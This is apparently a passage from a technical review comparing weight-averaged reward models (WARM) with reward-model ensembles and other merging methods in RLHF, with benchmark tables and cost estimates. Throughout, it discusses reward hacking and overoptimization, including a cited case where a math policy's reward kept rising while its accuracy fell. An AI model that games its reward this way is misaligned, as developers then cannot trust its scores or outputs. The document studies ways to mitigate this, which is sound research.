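Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used both WARM and prediction ensembles as baselines. Their own method, EPPO, looks for signs of reward hacking inside the policy. They define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and energy loss as the energy that goes in minus the energy that comes out. In the final layer, this loss grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most for responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked. EPPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

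$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{start}}(x) - \Delta E_{\text{policy}}(x)\big|$$

The two ΔE terms are the final layer's energy loss in the starting model and in the policy, and η sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty, this one doesn't directly limit how far the policy's output distribution can move.

The WARM baseline averaged six members and the ensembles had five. All the policies came from Llama3-8B, and GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of each baseline. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons that EPPO won, then the percentage it lost, and the rest were ties. A lower first number means a stronger baseline.

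| Baseline | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76 / 7 | 78 / 10 | 68 / 12 | 66 / 13 |
| Single model with KL penalty | 59 / 11 | 46 / 21 | 51 / 20 | 57 / 18 |
| Mean ensemble | 64 / 9 | 66 / 11 | 57 / 16 | 52 / 20 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 48 / 15 | 63 / 13 | 45 / 23 | 56 / 18 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 59 / 10 | 64 / 12 | 49 / 21 | 40 / 24 |
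| WARM | 56 / 11 | 57 / 15 | 53 / 19 | 43 / 23 |

WARM lost to EPPO less often than the mean ensemble did on all four test sets. Compared with the two more cautious ensembles, its results were mixed. The worst-case ensemble did better than WARM on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm (a set of general instructions), and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble did better on AlpacaFarm and the Reddit summaries. Averaged over the four sets, EPPO won 52% of comparisons with WARM, 53% with each cautious ensemble and 60% with the mean ensemble.

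The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how WARM would do directly against the mean ensemble. Counting a tie as half a win, EPPO scored 72.5% against WARM on helpfulness, or odds of 2.64 to 1, and 77.5% against the mean ensemble, or 3.44 to 1. Dividing the second odds by the first gives WARM odds of 1.31 to 1 against the mean ensemble, a win rate of about 57%. The same calculation gives about 58% on harmlessness, 54% on AlpacaFarm and 56% on the summaries. An advantage of this size is plausible, since averaging weights and averaging scores should in theory give similar results.

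The calculation assumes that a single scale of quality explains every comparison, which may be false. EPPO might beat WARM because its answers are more relevant, and beat the mean ensemble because its answers are shorter. The two results would then not show whether GPT-4 would prefer WARM or the mean ensemble in a direct comparison. The difference could also come from the extra member in the average or from chance in training the policies.

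For a developer, the comparison between WARM and a KL penalty may matter more than the differences between WARM and the ensembles. A single reward model with a KL penalty (second row of the table) lost to EPPO 53% of the time on average, about the same as WARM. It did better than WARM on harmlessness but worse on summaries. Miao and colleagues list the KL penalty as a separate baseline, so they apparently trained the WARM and ensemble policies without one. If so, averaging six models was no better overall than adding a simple penalty to one. Ramé and colleagues used WARM with a KL penalty, so it would be useful to know how much averaging adds when the penalty is already there.

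### Merging experts inside one reward model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) proposes a close relative of WARM that needs only one training run. The method turns an ordinary reward model into a mixture of experts by replacing the feed-forward block in each transformer layer with eight versions of it, called experts. For each token, a small network called a router chooses a few experts and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. One expert is always active, with a fixed weight α, so that it learns preferences that apply to all kinds of prompts. The others can specialize because the router sends them different tokens.

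After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer back into a single block:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} \bar g_e\,\Theta_e$$

Θ₀ holds the weights of the expert that is always active, Θₑ holds those of expert e, and ḡₑ is the average share the router gives to expert e. The merged reward model has the same size and shape as the original. WARM averages whole networks from separate runs, while this method averages parts of a single network that were trained together.

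Merging itself seems to have helped. With four or six experts active in training, the merged model led to higher gold scores in reinforcement learning than the unmerged mixture did. Yet their accuracy on three other preference datasets differed by at most 1.4 points. This is further evidence that averaging weights can reduce overoptimization without changing accuracy much.

For the comparison with WARM, the researchers used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a gold reward model based on Llama3-8B. WARM averaged the weights of three reward models trained with different learning rates, while the ensembles combined four trained with different random seeds. The KL coefficient was zero, so the reward included no penalty for drifting from the reference model.

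The merged model beat WARM on gold score with four or six active experts, but not with two. Fu and Xue also report that their method consistently beat the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles. If that includes the two-expert version, then WARM with three members did at least as well as a method that beat every four-member ensemble. This would agree with the Llama3-8B results on the mean ensemble, but would put WARM further ahead of the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles.

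There are good reasons to doubt how far this ranking generalizes. When GPT-4.1 nano judged the final policies, the four-expert version won 11.8% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.1%, with the rest tied, although its gold score was higher. Fu and Xue left WARM out of both these comparisons and their accuracy tests. The reward models were also weak. The ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right on only 44.6% of pairs in the helpfulness data, which is worse than guessing.

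### How well these studies tested WARM

Each of the three later studies proposes a rival method, and the number of members varied a good deal:

| Experiments | Base model | Members averaged | Members in ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WARM | PaLM-XXS | 2, 6 or 10 | 2 |
| PAR | Gemma2-2B | 5 | No ensemble tested |
| EPPO | Llama3-8B | 6 | 5 |
| UMM-RM | TinyLlama-1.1B | 3 | 4 |

The versions of WARM tested by Fu and colleagues and by Fu and Xue may be weaker than the original. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. In the PAR experiments, the highest learning rate among WARM's members was only 2.3 times the lowest, compared with ten times in the original work, and Fu and colleagues averaged all five members without selecting the best. Neither paper describes linear probing or starting the members from different checkpoints. The omission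 of linear probing could matter most, because Ramé and colleagues found that without it, averaging could perform worse than an ensemble.

Light tuning affects the other baselines too. Plain PPO with little or no KL penalty is easy to beat, so the gap between it and WARM could overstate WARM's advantage, even if WARM could have done better with more tuning. Comparisons of WARM with other remedies are more informative, but they depend on how well each method was tuned.

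A better test would use the same reward models for both methods, since averaging their weights requires no extra training. Researchers could train several policies with each reward, tune the KL penalty separately for each, and have people compare the best policy from each. So far, only DeepMind has compared policies trained on a weight average with policies trained on an ensemble of the same reward models, and that comparison used two members.

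### Newer tests of shared errors

*Alignment Tampering*, the 2026 study in which bias grew under WARM, promotes no rival reward model.

Other recent work has tested prediction ensembles, with mixed results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less weight to responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the policy update. One of its baselines was an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three reward models, each made smaller so that the ensemble would have no more total capacity than the single reward model used by the unmodified algorithm.

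On Reddit summaries, the ensemble did worse than the unmodified algorithm for all four policies tested. With the ensemble, the smallest policy beat a human-written summary 6.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% without it. For the largest policy, the figures were 81.8% and 89.9%. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble did better for both policies, with 38.3% against 26.9% for one and 46.9% against 42.3% for the other. Several of the ensemble's results come from a single training run. The small size of the ensemble's members may partly explain its poor results on the summaries, but Ono and colleagues found that larger members didn't help the smallest policy there.

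Combining very different models is not a complete solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy to solve grade-school math problems, with a reward based on how likely four language models were to answer "Yes" when evaluating a solution. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others were frozen models from three different developers. Averaging their judgments gave a smoother reward than using a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

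Math problems have known answers, so this decline can't be due to a flaw in a gold model or a judge. The evaluators were not reward models trained on preferences, so the comparison with WARM is loose. But they had different architectures and separate pretraining, so they differed from one another far more than WARM's members can. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that such differences may not be enough, because different seeds, or even different models, don't guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization eventually finds.

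## What does averaging save and give up compared with an ensemble, and who uses it?

An average of six reward models needs one sixth of the memory and computation that an ensemble of the same six needs to score a response. Training takes just as much computation. But with averaging, the developer can no longer see where the members disagree and can only use members with the same architecture and pretraining. Google DeepMind and Meta have both averaged reward models while building released language models, but neither isolated how much averaging contributed.

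### Memory and computation

A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so a network with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB for its weights. The memory figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) follow the same arithmetic, with 24 GB for a 12-billion-parameter model and 54 GB for one with 27 billion. For six reward models of 8 billion parameters each, the costs are:

| | One model | Average of six | Ensemble of six |
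|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 96 GB |
| Forward passes per response | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning runs | 1 | 6 | 6 |

During reinforcement learning, memory also has to hold the policy, the value model and the starting model used for the KL penalty. If these have 8 billion parameters each, their weights take up 48 GB. An averaged reward model brings the total to 64 GB and an ensemble to 144 GB, before counting the extra memory that training needs.

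How much computation averaging saves depends on the size of the reward models. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a full training step takes six. Generating a response, running the starting model, and updating the policy and value model add up to 16 operations per parameter. An averaged reward model of the same size adds 2, and an ensemble of six adds 12. Training with the ensemble therefore takes about 56% more computation than training with the averaged model.

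In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, though, the reward models had 1 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion. By the same arithmetic, six separate reward models would have added only about 8% to the total. They limited their ensemble to two members "for computational reasons", which may have meant memory or the engineering work of running many networks at once. They also note that larger reward models consistently perform better, and the saving matters much more for those.

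Averaging saves a larger share of the compute in best-of-N, which has no training step. If the policy and reward models are the same size, generating a response and scoring it with one reward model takes 4 operations per parameter, while generating it and scoring it with six takes 14. Merging also suits the value models that Xie and colleagues used to guide generation, because these models run repeatedly while the response is being written.

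A developer can shrink an ensemble by storing its weights less precisely. The 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B takes up 6.6 GB instead of 24 GB. At that ratio, an ensemble of six 8-billion-parameter models would need about 26 GB, making it much easier to fit on one machine. The averaged model would also shrink, to about 4.4 GB, so the ensemble would still be six times as large.

### The cost of training the members

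An averaged reward model takes no more computation to run than a single model, but all its members still have to be trained. Each of Ramé and colleagues' reward model training runs processed 1.28 million comparisons, or 2.56 million summaries. Training on a summary takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, so training five extra members takes about as much as scoring 38 million summaries. A reinforcement learning run of 3,500 steps scores 448,000. Averaging the six members instead of running them separately saves about 2.2 million forward passes in that run, roughly a seventeenth of the computation needed to train the five extra members.

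The extra compute for training several members is easier to justify if the developer uses the resulting reward model for many policies or to sort through millions of responses. If a search over training settings has already produced the members, neither averaging nor an ensemble requires extra training. With either method, the developer can train all the members at the same time on separate machines, because the runs don't have to communicate with one another.

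One kind of ensemble saves memory and compute by sharing one network among several output layers, or heads. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model led to gold scores similar to those from three full reward models, with much less memory and training time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and a single forward pass produced all ten scores.

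### Losing sight of disagreement

An averaged model returns one score, which doesn't show how much its members' scores would have differed. In the earlier example, four members gave a response 0.5 and a fifth wrongly gave it 4. An ensemble exposes the outlier, so the developer can lower the reward. A weight average that closely follows the mean of the members' scores would return about 1.2, the same as if all five had given 1.2.

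Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty most often measure it by the variance across ensemble members, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for such models. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items to show to users, for example, scores each list by the ensemble's mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The members start from different weights and train on different batches of data, which should make their errors less alike. The researchers compared this ensemble only with a single reward model, so they can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of taking a mean.

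Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also help identify which new examples are worth labeling. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses it this way for models that score each step of a solution. It combines disagreement with a measure of uncertainty in the model's own prediction, and finds that the two complement each other.

A developer who averages can recover some of this information by keeping the members. Running all six on one response in fifty would add 12% to the compute used for scoring, and would show whether they disagreed more as the policy drifted. The developer could treat growing disagreement as a warning to stop training, but could not use it to lower the reward for the other 49 responses.

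A single network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Some reward models output a mean and a variance instead of one score. The Laplace approximation instead estimates how far the weights could change while still fitting the data, and how much the score would change as a result. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that is about as accurate as ordinary reward models and gives higher uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data. A developer could try averaging the weights of several such models, but would need to test the resulting model's uncertainty estimates.

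The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is not a good substitute for the disagreement among an ensemble's members. A small gap means that the model rates the two responses about equally. But on unfamiliar text, a reward model can give a bad response a very high score, which makes the gap large.

### Does the lost signal matter?

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that a plain mean often does about as well as rules that take uncertainty into account, citing Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results support this. In Coste and colleagues' tests with swapped labels, however, only the rules that take uncertainty into account prevented overoptimization. This exception is awkward for WARM because noisy labels are one of the two problems it is supposed to solve.

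Miao and colleagues' indirect comparison offers a better defense of WARM, which roughly matched the cautious ensembles without using disagreement between models. If that result holds up, weight averaging makes up for the missing signal in some other way, perhaps by suppressing what only a few of the averaged models have learned.

Disagreement may also be a weak signal of error when the ensemble's members are closely related. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarization in which an ensemble of heads on a shared network gave better-calibrated probabilities, but its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They suspect this depends on the task, and their own heads did capture uncertainty usefully on general instructions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* concludes that the disagreement among its ten heads reflects real differences in what they learned. But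 a penalty for disagreement only helps if the heads disagree more where they are wrong, and real differences don't guarantee that.

WARM's members differ in all their weights, so their disagreement is probably more useful than disagreement between heads on one network, but they have much more in common than separately pretrained models do. Averaging the weights loses this disagreement. A developer who would otherwise take a plain mean of the members' scores would not use it during reinforcement learning. The loss matters to someone who needs to catch individual unreliable scores or choose which responses to send to human labelers.

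### The same architecture and pretraining

Reward models can be averaged only if they share an architecture and a pretrained network, which rules out most combinations of existing models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) covers ten open reward models from the top 40 of a public leaderboard. They were built on five base models, with no more than three sharing the same one. A developer could combine all ten in an ensemble after putting their scores on a common scale, but could average the weights of at most three, and only if their output layers also matched.

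A developer who switches to a newer base model has to train a new set of reward models to average, because the old ones can't be averaged with the new. With an ensemble, the developer could keep the old reward models and add the new one.

The loss of diversity matters more, since Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles gained much more when their members were pretrained separately. But pretraining several networks just to improve a reward model would be very expensive.

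### A bias that every member shares

Neither weight averaging nor an ensemble removes a mistake that all the reward models make. Suppose that each of six reward models adds 0.01 points for every word in a response. Padding a response with 100 words then raises all six scores by 1 point, so the mean and the lowest score also rise by 1. The variance doesn't change, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't discourage the padding. The weight-averaged model also keeps the bias, since all six models learned it.

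When ensemble members share a bias, their disagreement can understate their error. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single member then has a typical error of 1.12. Averaging the scores of six members reduces this to 1.02, and adding more members cannot bring it below 1. The members differ from one another by only about 0.5, so their disagreement makes them look about twice as reliable as they are.

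Some shared biases come from preference data, such as when tired labelers choose longer answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces others to the base model. Members of a weight average share both sources. An ensemble can include models with different pretraining, but if they all learn from the same preferences, they may still reward length. *OneTrans-GSR* acknowledges that its ensemble does not correct biases common to all members.

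Ramé and colleagues suggest two other remedies. Invariance regularization discourages a model from relying on features whose connection to the right answer changes between groups of data. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features but fits a new output layer, usually on a small set of chosen data. To reduce a preference for length, for example, a developer could retrain the output layer on pairs in which the longer response is better half the time. Both remedies require data in which the shortcut fails, so the developer needs some idea of what the shortcut is. Either could be combined with averaging.

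### Averaged reward models in released systems

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, its 2025 family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage used "improved versions" of WARM and two related methods, BOND (which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N) and WARP (which averages policies). Google DeepMind does not describe the improvements. The averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, supplied only part of the reward. The reward also came from running the policy's code and checking its answers to math problems against the correct ones.

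Gemma 3 was much better than Gemma 2, but the reported results don't show how much averaging reward models contributed. In blind comparisons by human raters, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a preliminary Elo rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size, so raters should prefer the newer model about 66% of the time. Google DeepMind had also changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the rest of the post-training. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the score rose from 55.6% to 89.0%, but there the policy could learn from correct answers instead of a reward model. The experiments that isolate individual design choices cover things like attention layers and image resolution, and none compares an averaged reward model with a single one.

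Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode. Google DeepMind may therefore still be using WARM, but the similarity is the only evidence for this, since the report's account of instruction tuning doesn't mention reward models.

Meta averaged reward models when it trained Llama 3 (2024), and it also averaged models at two other stages of post-training. The members came from experiments with different training settings or different versions of the data, so Meta probably didn't have to train them specially for averaging. Varying the data goes further than WARM, whose members all learn from the same preferences. Meta used the reward model mainly to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, then trained the language model on the chosen responses. This is a form of best-of-N, and in DeepMind's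 experiments, averaging helped less with best-of-N than with reinforcement learning.

For very large models, the memory saved could be enough to justify averaging. A reward model as large as the biggest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, would need 810 GB for its weights, and an ensemble of six would need almost 4.9 terabytes. A company that already has the members can average them with very little computation, so averaging may be reasonable even if the company expects only a small benefit. Two large developers used averaging for Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which shows that they found it practical but is weak evidence of how much it improved their models.

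A smaller release offers a rare comparison of a merged reward model with its members. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, trained two reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B and averaged them with equal weights. They report these scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
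|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 94.3 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| Second member | 94.4 | 95.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
| Average | 95.1 | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 |

The merged model scored 0.7 points higher overall than the better member. The true gain may be closer to 0.5, because the second member's four category scores have a mean of 94.6, not 94.4. Either figure is similar to the gains in DeepMind's two-member tests. On safety, however, the merged model scored lower than the first member and slightly below the midpoint of the two members' scores.

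The merged model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, but averaging was only part of the reason. The next model scored 94.3, so the second of the two merged models would have narrowly led on its own. Yang and colleagues had also given more weight to comparisons with a clear winner and added a hidden layer to the output head. That layer could have interfered with averaging, because two heads that start from different random weights won't have their units in matching order. The good scores suggest that the heads did match, perhaps because both runs started from the same initial head.

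These results measure accuracy, not the quality of a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, because the outcome also depends on the developer's training setup. It therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of just downloading the model. For a merged reward model, this means training all the members again, so the developer would save compute on scoring but not on training.

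## Can reward models trained for different purposes be merged?

Developers can often merge models trained for different purposes, as long as the models share a pretrained network. The gains can be much larger than those from averaging models trained on one dataset. In one case, merging a reward model with a language model specialized in mathematics raised the reward model's accuracy on math problems by 30 points. But the results are less dependable, and a recent attempt to merge a text-to-image reward model with its own base model failed.

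### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Ramé and colleagues tested a simple case by fine-tuning two reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, one only on comparisons of helpfulness and the other only on comparisons of harmlessness. They found that a mixture of the two models' weights could judge by both criteria, and they present this as a direction for future research.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea more fully with their merged value models. They compared each mixture's reward on each objective with the matching weighted mean of its members' rewards. Mixtures that combined helpfulness with either harmlessness or humor clearly beat that mean. Most mixtures that combined two measures of summary quality also beat it, and a few fell slightly short.

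The interpolation coefficient λ has a different role when the merged reward models were trained for different purposes. When two reward models learn from the same data, each score is roughly a shared judgment plus an individual error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the mixture's error is (1 − λ)² + λ² times that of one model, which is lowest at λ = 0.5. The only aim in this case is to reduce noise, so the same λ is best for every developer.

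When the merged reward models have different objectives, the mixing weight λ determines which responses score highest. Suppose a user asks a slightly risky question. A full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. If λ is the harmlessness model's share and merging roughly averages the scores, the full answer gets 2 − 3λ and the refusal gets λ. The full answer scores higher when λ is below 0.5, and the refusal scores higher when it is above. The developer can't determine which outcome is right by adding more models or data.

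Equal shares don't guarantee equal influence either, because the two models may score on different scales. Random label errors shrink the gaps between scores, as in the earlier example where a gap fell from 2.2 to 0.85. If the harmlessness labels were that noisy, the harmlessness scores in this example would shrink to about −0.4 and 0.4, and the full answer would easily win at λ = 0.5. A developer using an ensemble can rescale each model's scores before combining them, but with a merged model it is simpler to adjust λ and check the result on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

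The theory behind WARM's resistance to noise also suggests a drawback to merging reward models trained for different purposes. Under this theory, a feature that only one of two members has learned gets a quarter of its original weight in the averaged model, compared with half in an ensemble. This reduction is useful if the feature is a memorized mistake, but not if the harmlessness model uses it to identify what is dangerous. The results for value models suggest that the loss is usually modest in practice.

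### Adding knowledge of mathematics or code

Preference data for a specialist subject are expensive because the labelers have to be experts, but language models fine-tuned on such subjects are easier to find. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore merged a general reward model with a specialist language model that had not been trained to score responses.

DogeRM merges the two models in three parts:

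- In the transformer layers, which make up most of the network, each weight is λ times the language model's weight plus 1 − λ times the reward model's.
- The embeddings, which turn pieces of text into numbers, get the same weighted average where both models have an entry. Otherwise DogeRM copies the only one available.
- The output layer comes entirely from the reward model, since the language model's output layer predicts text instead of giving a score.

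Lin and colleagues merged a reward model based on Llama 2 7B with two math models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a code model of their own. They used λ = 0.35, so about two thirds of each merged weight came from the reward model. The first three columns below give accuracy on RewardBench. The last gives the share of grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark solved when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

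| Reward model | Math | Code | Hard chat | Best of 16 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| Merged with code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 45.6% | Not tested |

Merging in the math models improved accuracy on math by 11 and 17 points, while merging in the code model improved it by less than 4. This is good evidence that the merge transferred knowledge of mathematics. The evidence for code is weaker, because the math model MetaMath helped with RewardBench's code pairs slightly more than the code model did. The code model also made no difference when the reward model chose among 16 programs. Accuracy on hard chat pairs fell by 2 to 3 points in every merge.

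A reward model based on Mistral, another open language model, improved even more, with its math accuracy rising from 55.0% to 85.0% after it was merged with a newer version of MAmmoTH. But its best-of-16 result on GSM8K rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Again, the change in pairwise accuracy was a poor guide to the practical benefit, though this time the accuracy gain was the larger of the two.

DogeRM needs a small set of labeled comparisons from the specialist subject to choose λ. Lin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the reward model on those comparisons instead of merging. Fine-tuning on the math comparisons raised RewardBench math accuracy by only 0.5 points and did not improve the best-of-16 result. The merge evidently added knowledge that a small set of comparisons doesn't contain.

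Lin and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend a value between 0.2 and 0.5. Accuracy fell when the language model's share was large, probably because the output layer was trained on the reward model's features, not the language model's. As λ rose, the gap between the scores of good and bad answers grew and then shrank for math, but shrank throughout for code. A smaller gap could slow reinforcement learning even if accuracy improves, but Lin and colleagues did not train any policies.

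A developer can merge models for more than one subject into a reward model. With shares of 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model, math accuracy was again 85.2% and code accuracy was 83.0%. But math and code are closely related, and it is unclear whether subjects such as math and medicine would combine as well.

### From text to images

A reward model trained on text can't process images, so it can't assess whether "It's a cat" correctly describes a picture. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) enabled a text reward model to assess such descriptions without further training by merging it with Llama 3.2 Vision, a model that answers questions about images. Both models derive from Llama 3.1 8B.

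The merged model keeps the vision model's image encoder and the adapter that connects the encoder to the language model. It also keeps the text reward model's output layer. Merging combines the embeddings and transformer layers that both models have.

Li and colleagues compared a weighted average with several alternatives, the simplest of which is task arithmetic. It adds up the changes that each model made to the pretrained weights:

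$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{vision}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{RM}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Setting λ = 0.5 gives an equal weighted average, which halves both changes. Setting λ = 1 keeps both in full, which makes sense when the models have learned different skills, since halving each change may weaken both skills. The DARE method also drops a random part of each change and scales up the rest, which leaves fewer places where the two changes can conflict.

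They chose the merging settings on 400 labeled examples. These are the results on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs about images, and on two sets of questions for which the model chose the best of eight answers:

| Method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% | 29.2% |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
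| Text reward model alone | 38.9% | 42.6% | 29.8% |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8% | 43.2% | 30.9% |
| Weighted average | 51.0% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 59.7% | 58.8% | 30.3% |

Nearly all the merged models beat both of the models they were made from, but those models were easy to beat because they often did worse than chance. On VL-RewardBench, the weighted average gained only one point over random choice, while task arithmetic gained about eight, which suggests that simple averaging is not the best way to combine different skills. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, no method gained more than a few points.

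The merged models did use the images. When the images were removed, the accuracy of task arithmetic with DARE fell from 59.7% to 44.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 58.8% to 36.2% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Accuracy rose slightly on MMMU-Pro, perhaps because those questions depend more on reasoning than on the picture. Merging also takes little compute. Building the weighted averages for 11 values of λ took about 1.5 hours on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues, too, did not test their models in reinforcement learning.

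### When merging with the base model fails

A text-to-image reward model scores how well a generated picture fits its prompt and how good it looks. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that preference training damages the visual skills this requires. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, predicts human preferences 10 points more accurately than the vision-language model it was built on. But its average accuracy at picking the correct one of two captions for an image is 76.5%, compared with 89.4% for the base model.

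Merging the two kinds of model looks like a natural remedy. Averaging the image model CLIP with a fine-tuned version of itself had improved accuracy on unfamiliar images in earlier research. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 120,000 preference pairs and then mixed it with its base model:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

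On both preference pairs and caption tests, no mixture beat the better of the two original models. On preference pairs, the mixtures were more accurate than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, but less accurate than the fine-tuned model or at best equal to it. On the caption tests, they scored below that line and did especially badly when most of the weights came from the base model.

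Su and colleagues explain that linear mode connectivity concerns the task the models were fine-tuned for, predicting preferences. It does not guarantee performance on other tasks. This explains why the failure is possible, but not why merging worked in DogeRM and with Llama 3.2 Vision.

Mixing in MAmmoTH adds the changes from its mathematics training, while mixing in a base model only reverses part of the preference training. That reversal helps if the training went too far in a useful direction. But Su and colleagues found that earlier checkpoints had even worse visual understanding than later ones, so undoing some of the training was unlikely to restore that understanding.

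The output layer may be another part of the problem. It is trained on the fine-tuned network's features, and its scores may be less accurate when the features come mostly from the base model. DogeRM also did badly when the reward model supplied too small a share of the weights. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Instead of adding an output layer, they trained the model's existing probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether an image matches a prompt. This preserved most of the model's visual understanding, but preference accuracy was 2 points lower than with a new output layer. The merged network may therefore retain the base model's knowledge without the output layer being able to use it. This is a conjecture, since they did not directly test the output layer's role in merging.

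Changing the data worked better. Su and colleagues added training pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that the model can't succeed by choosing the prettier picture. With these pairs making up about a quarter of the data, the reward model predicted preferences about as well as the best existing ones and had much better visual understanding. Using it for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning also produced better images.

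### Averaging policies instead of reward models

A developer who wants to balance several objectives can also merge at a later stage, by averaging policies trained on different rewards, as Rame and colleagues did in *Rewarded soups*. This lets the developer choose λ after reinforcement learning. Offering users 11 balances between two objectives then takes only two training runs, whereas merged reward models would require 11 because each balance is a different reward.

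*Rewarded Soups* tested averaging the weights of policies trained on different rewards. It used Llama 7B to summarize news and Reddit posts, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The baseline was a set of policies each trained on a different weighted sum of the two scores, which takes more training. The paper scored each method by how far its policies fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging did slightly worse than the baseline on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

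Averaging policies doesn't always give the same result as training one policy on the averaged reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a "policy" that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4\,(y+1)^2$$

The best policy for the first reward is (1, 1) and the best for the second is (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), where the mean of the two rewards is −3.5. Training directly on the mean reward would lead to (2, −0.6), where the mean reward is −2.6. The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so the best compromise has a y much closer to −1 than to 1, but an equal average ignores this difference.

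Choosing a better λ, with a share of 0.71 for the second policy, raises the mean reward to −2.86. No λ can reach −2.6, because the point (2, −0.6) is not on the line between the two policies. If both rewards were equally sensitive to each weight, the equal average would be optimal. Xie and colleagues propose training each policy on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, before averaging. In this example, that gives (2, −0.58), which is very close to the optimum.

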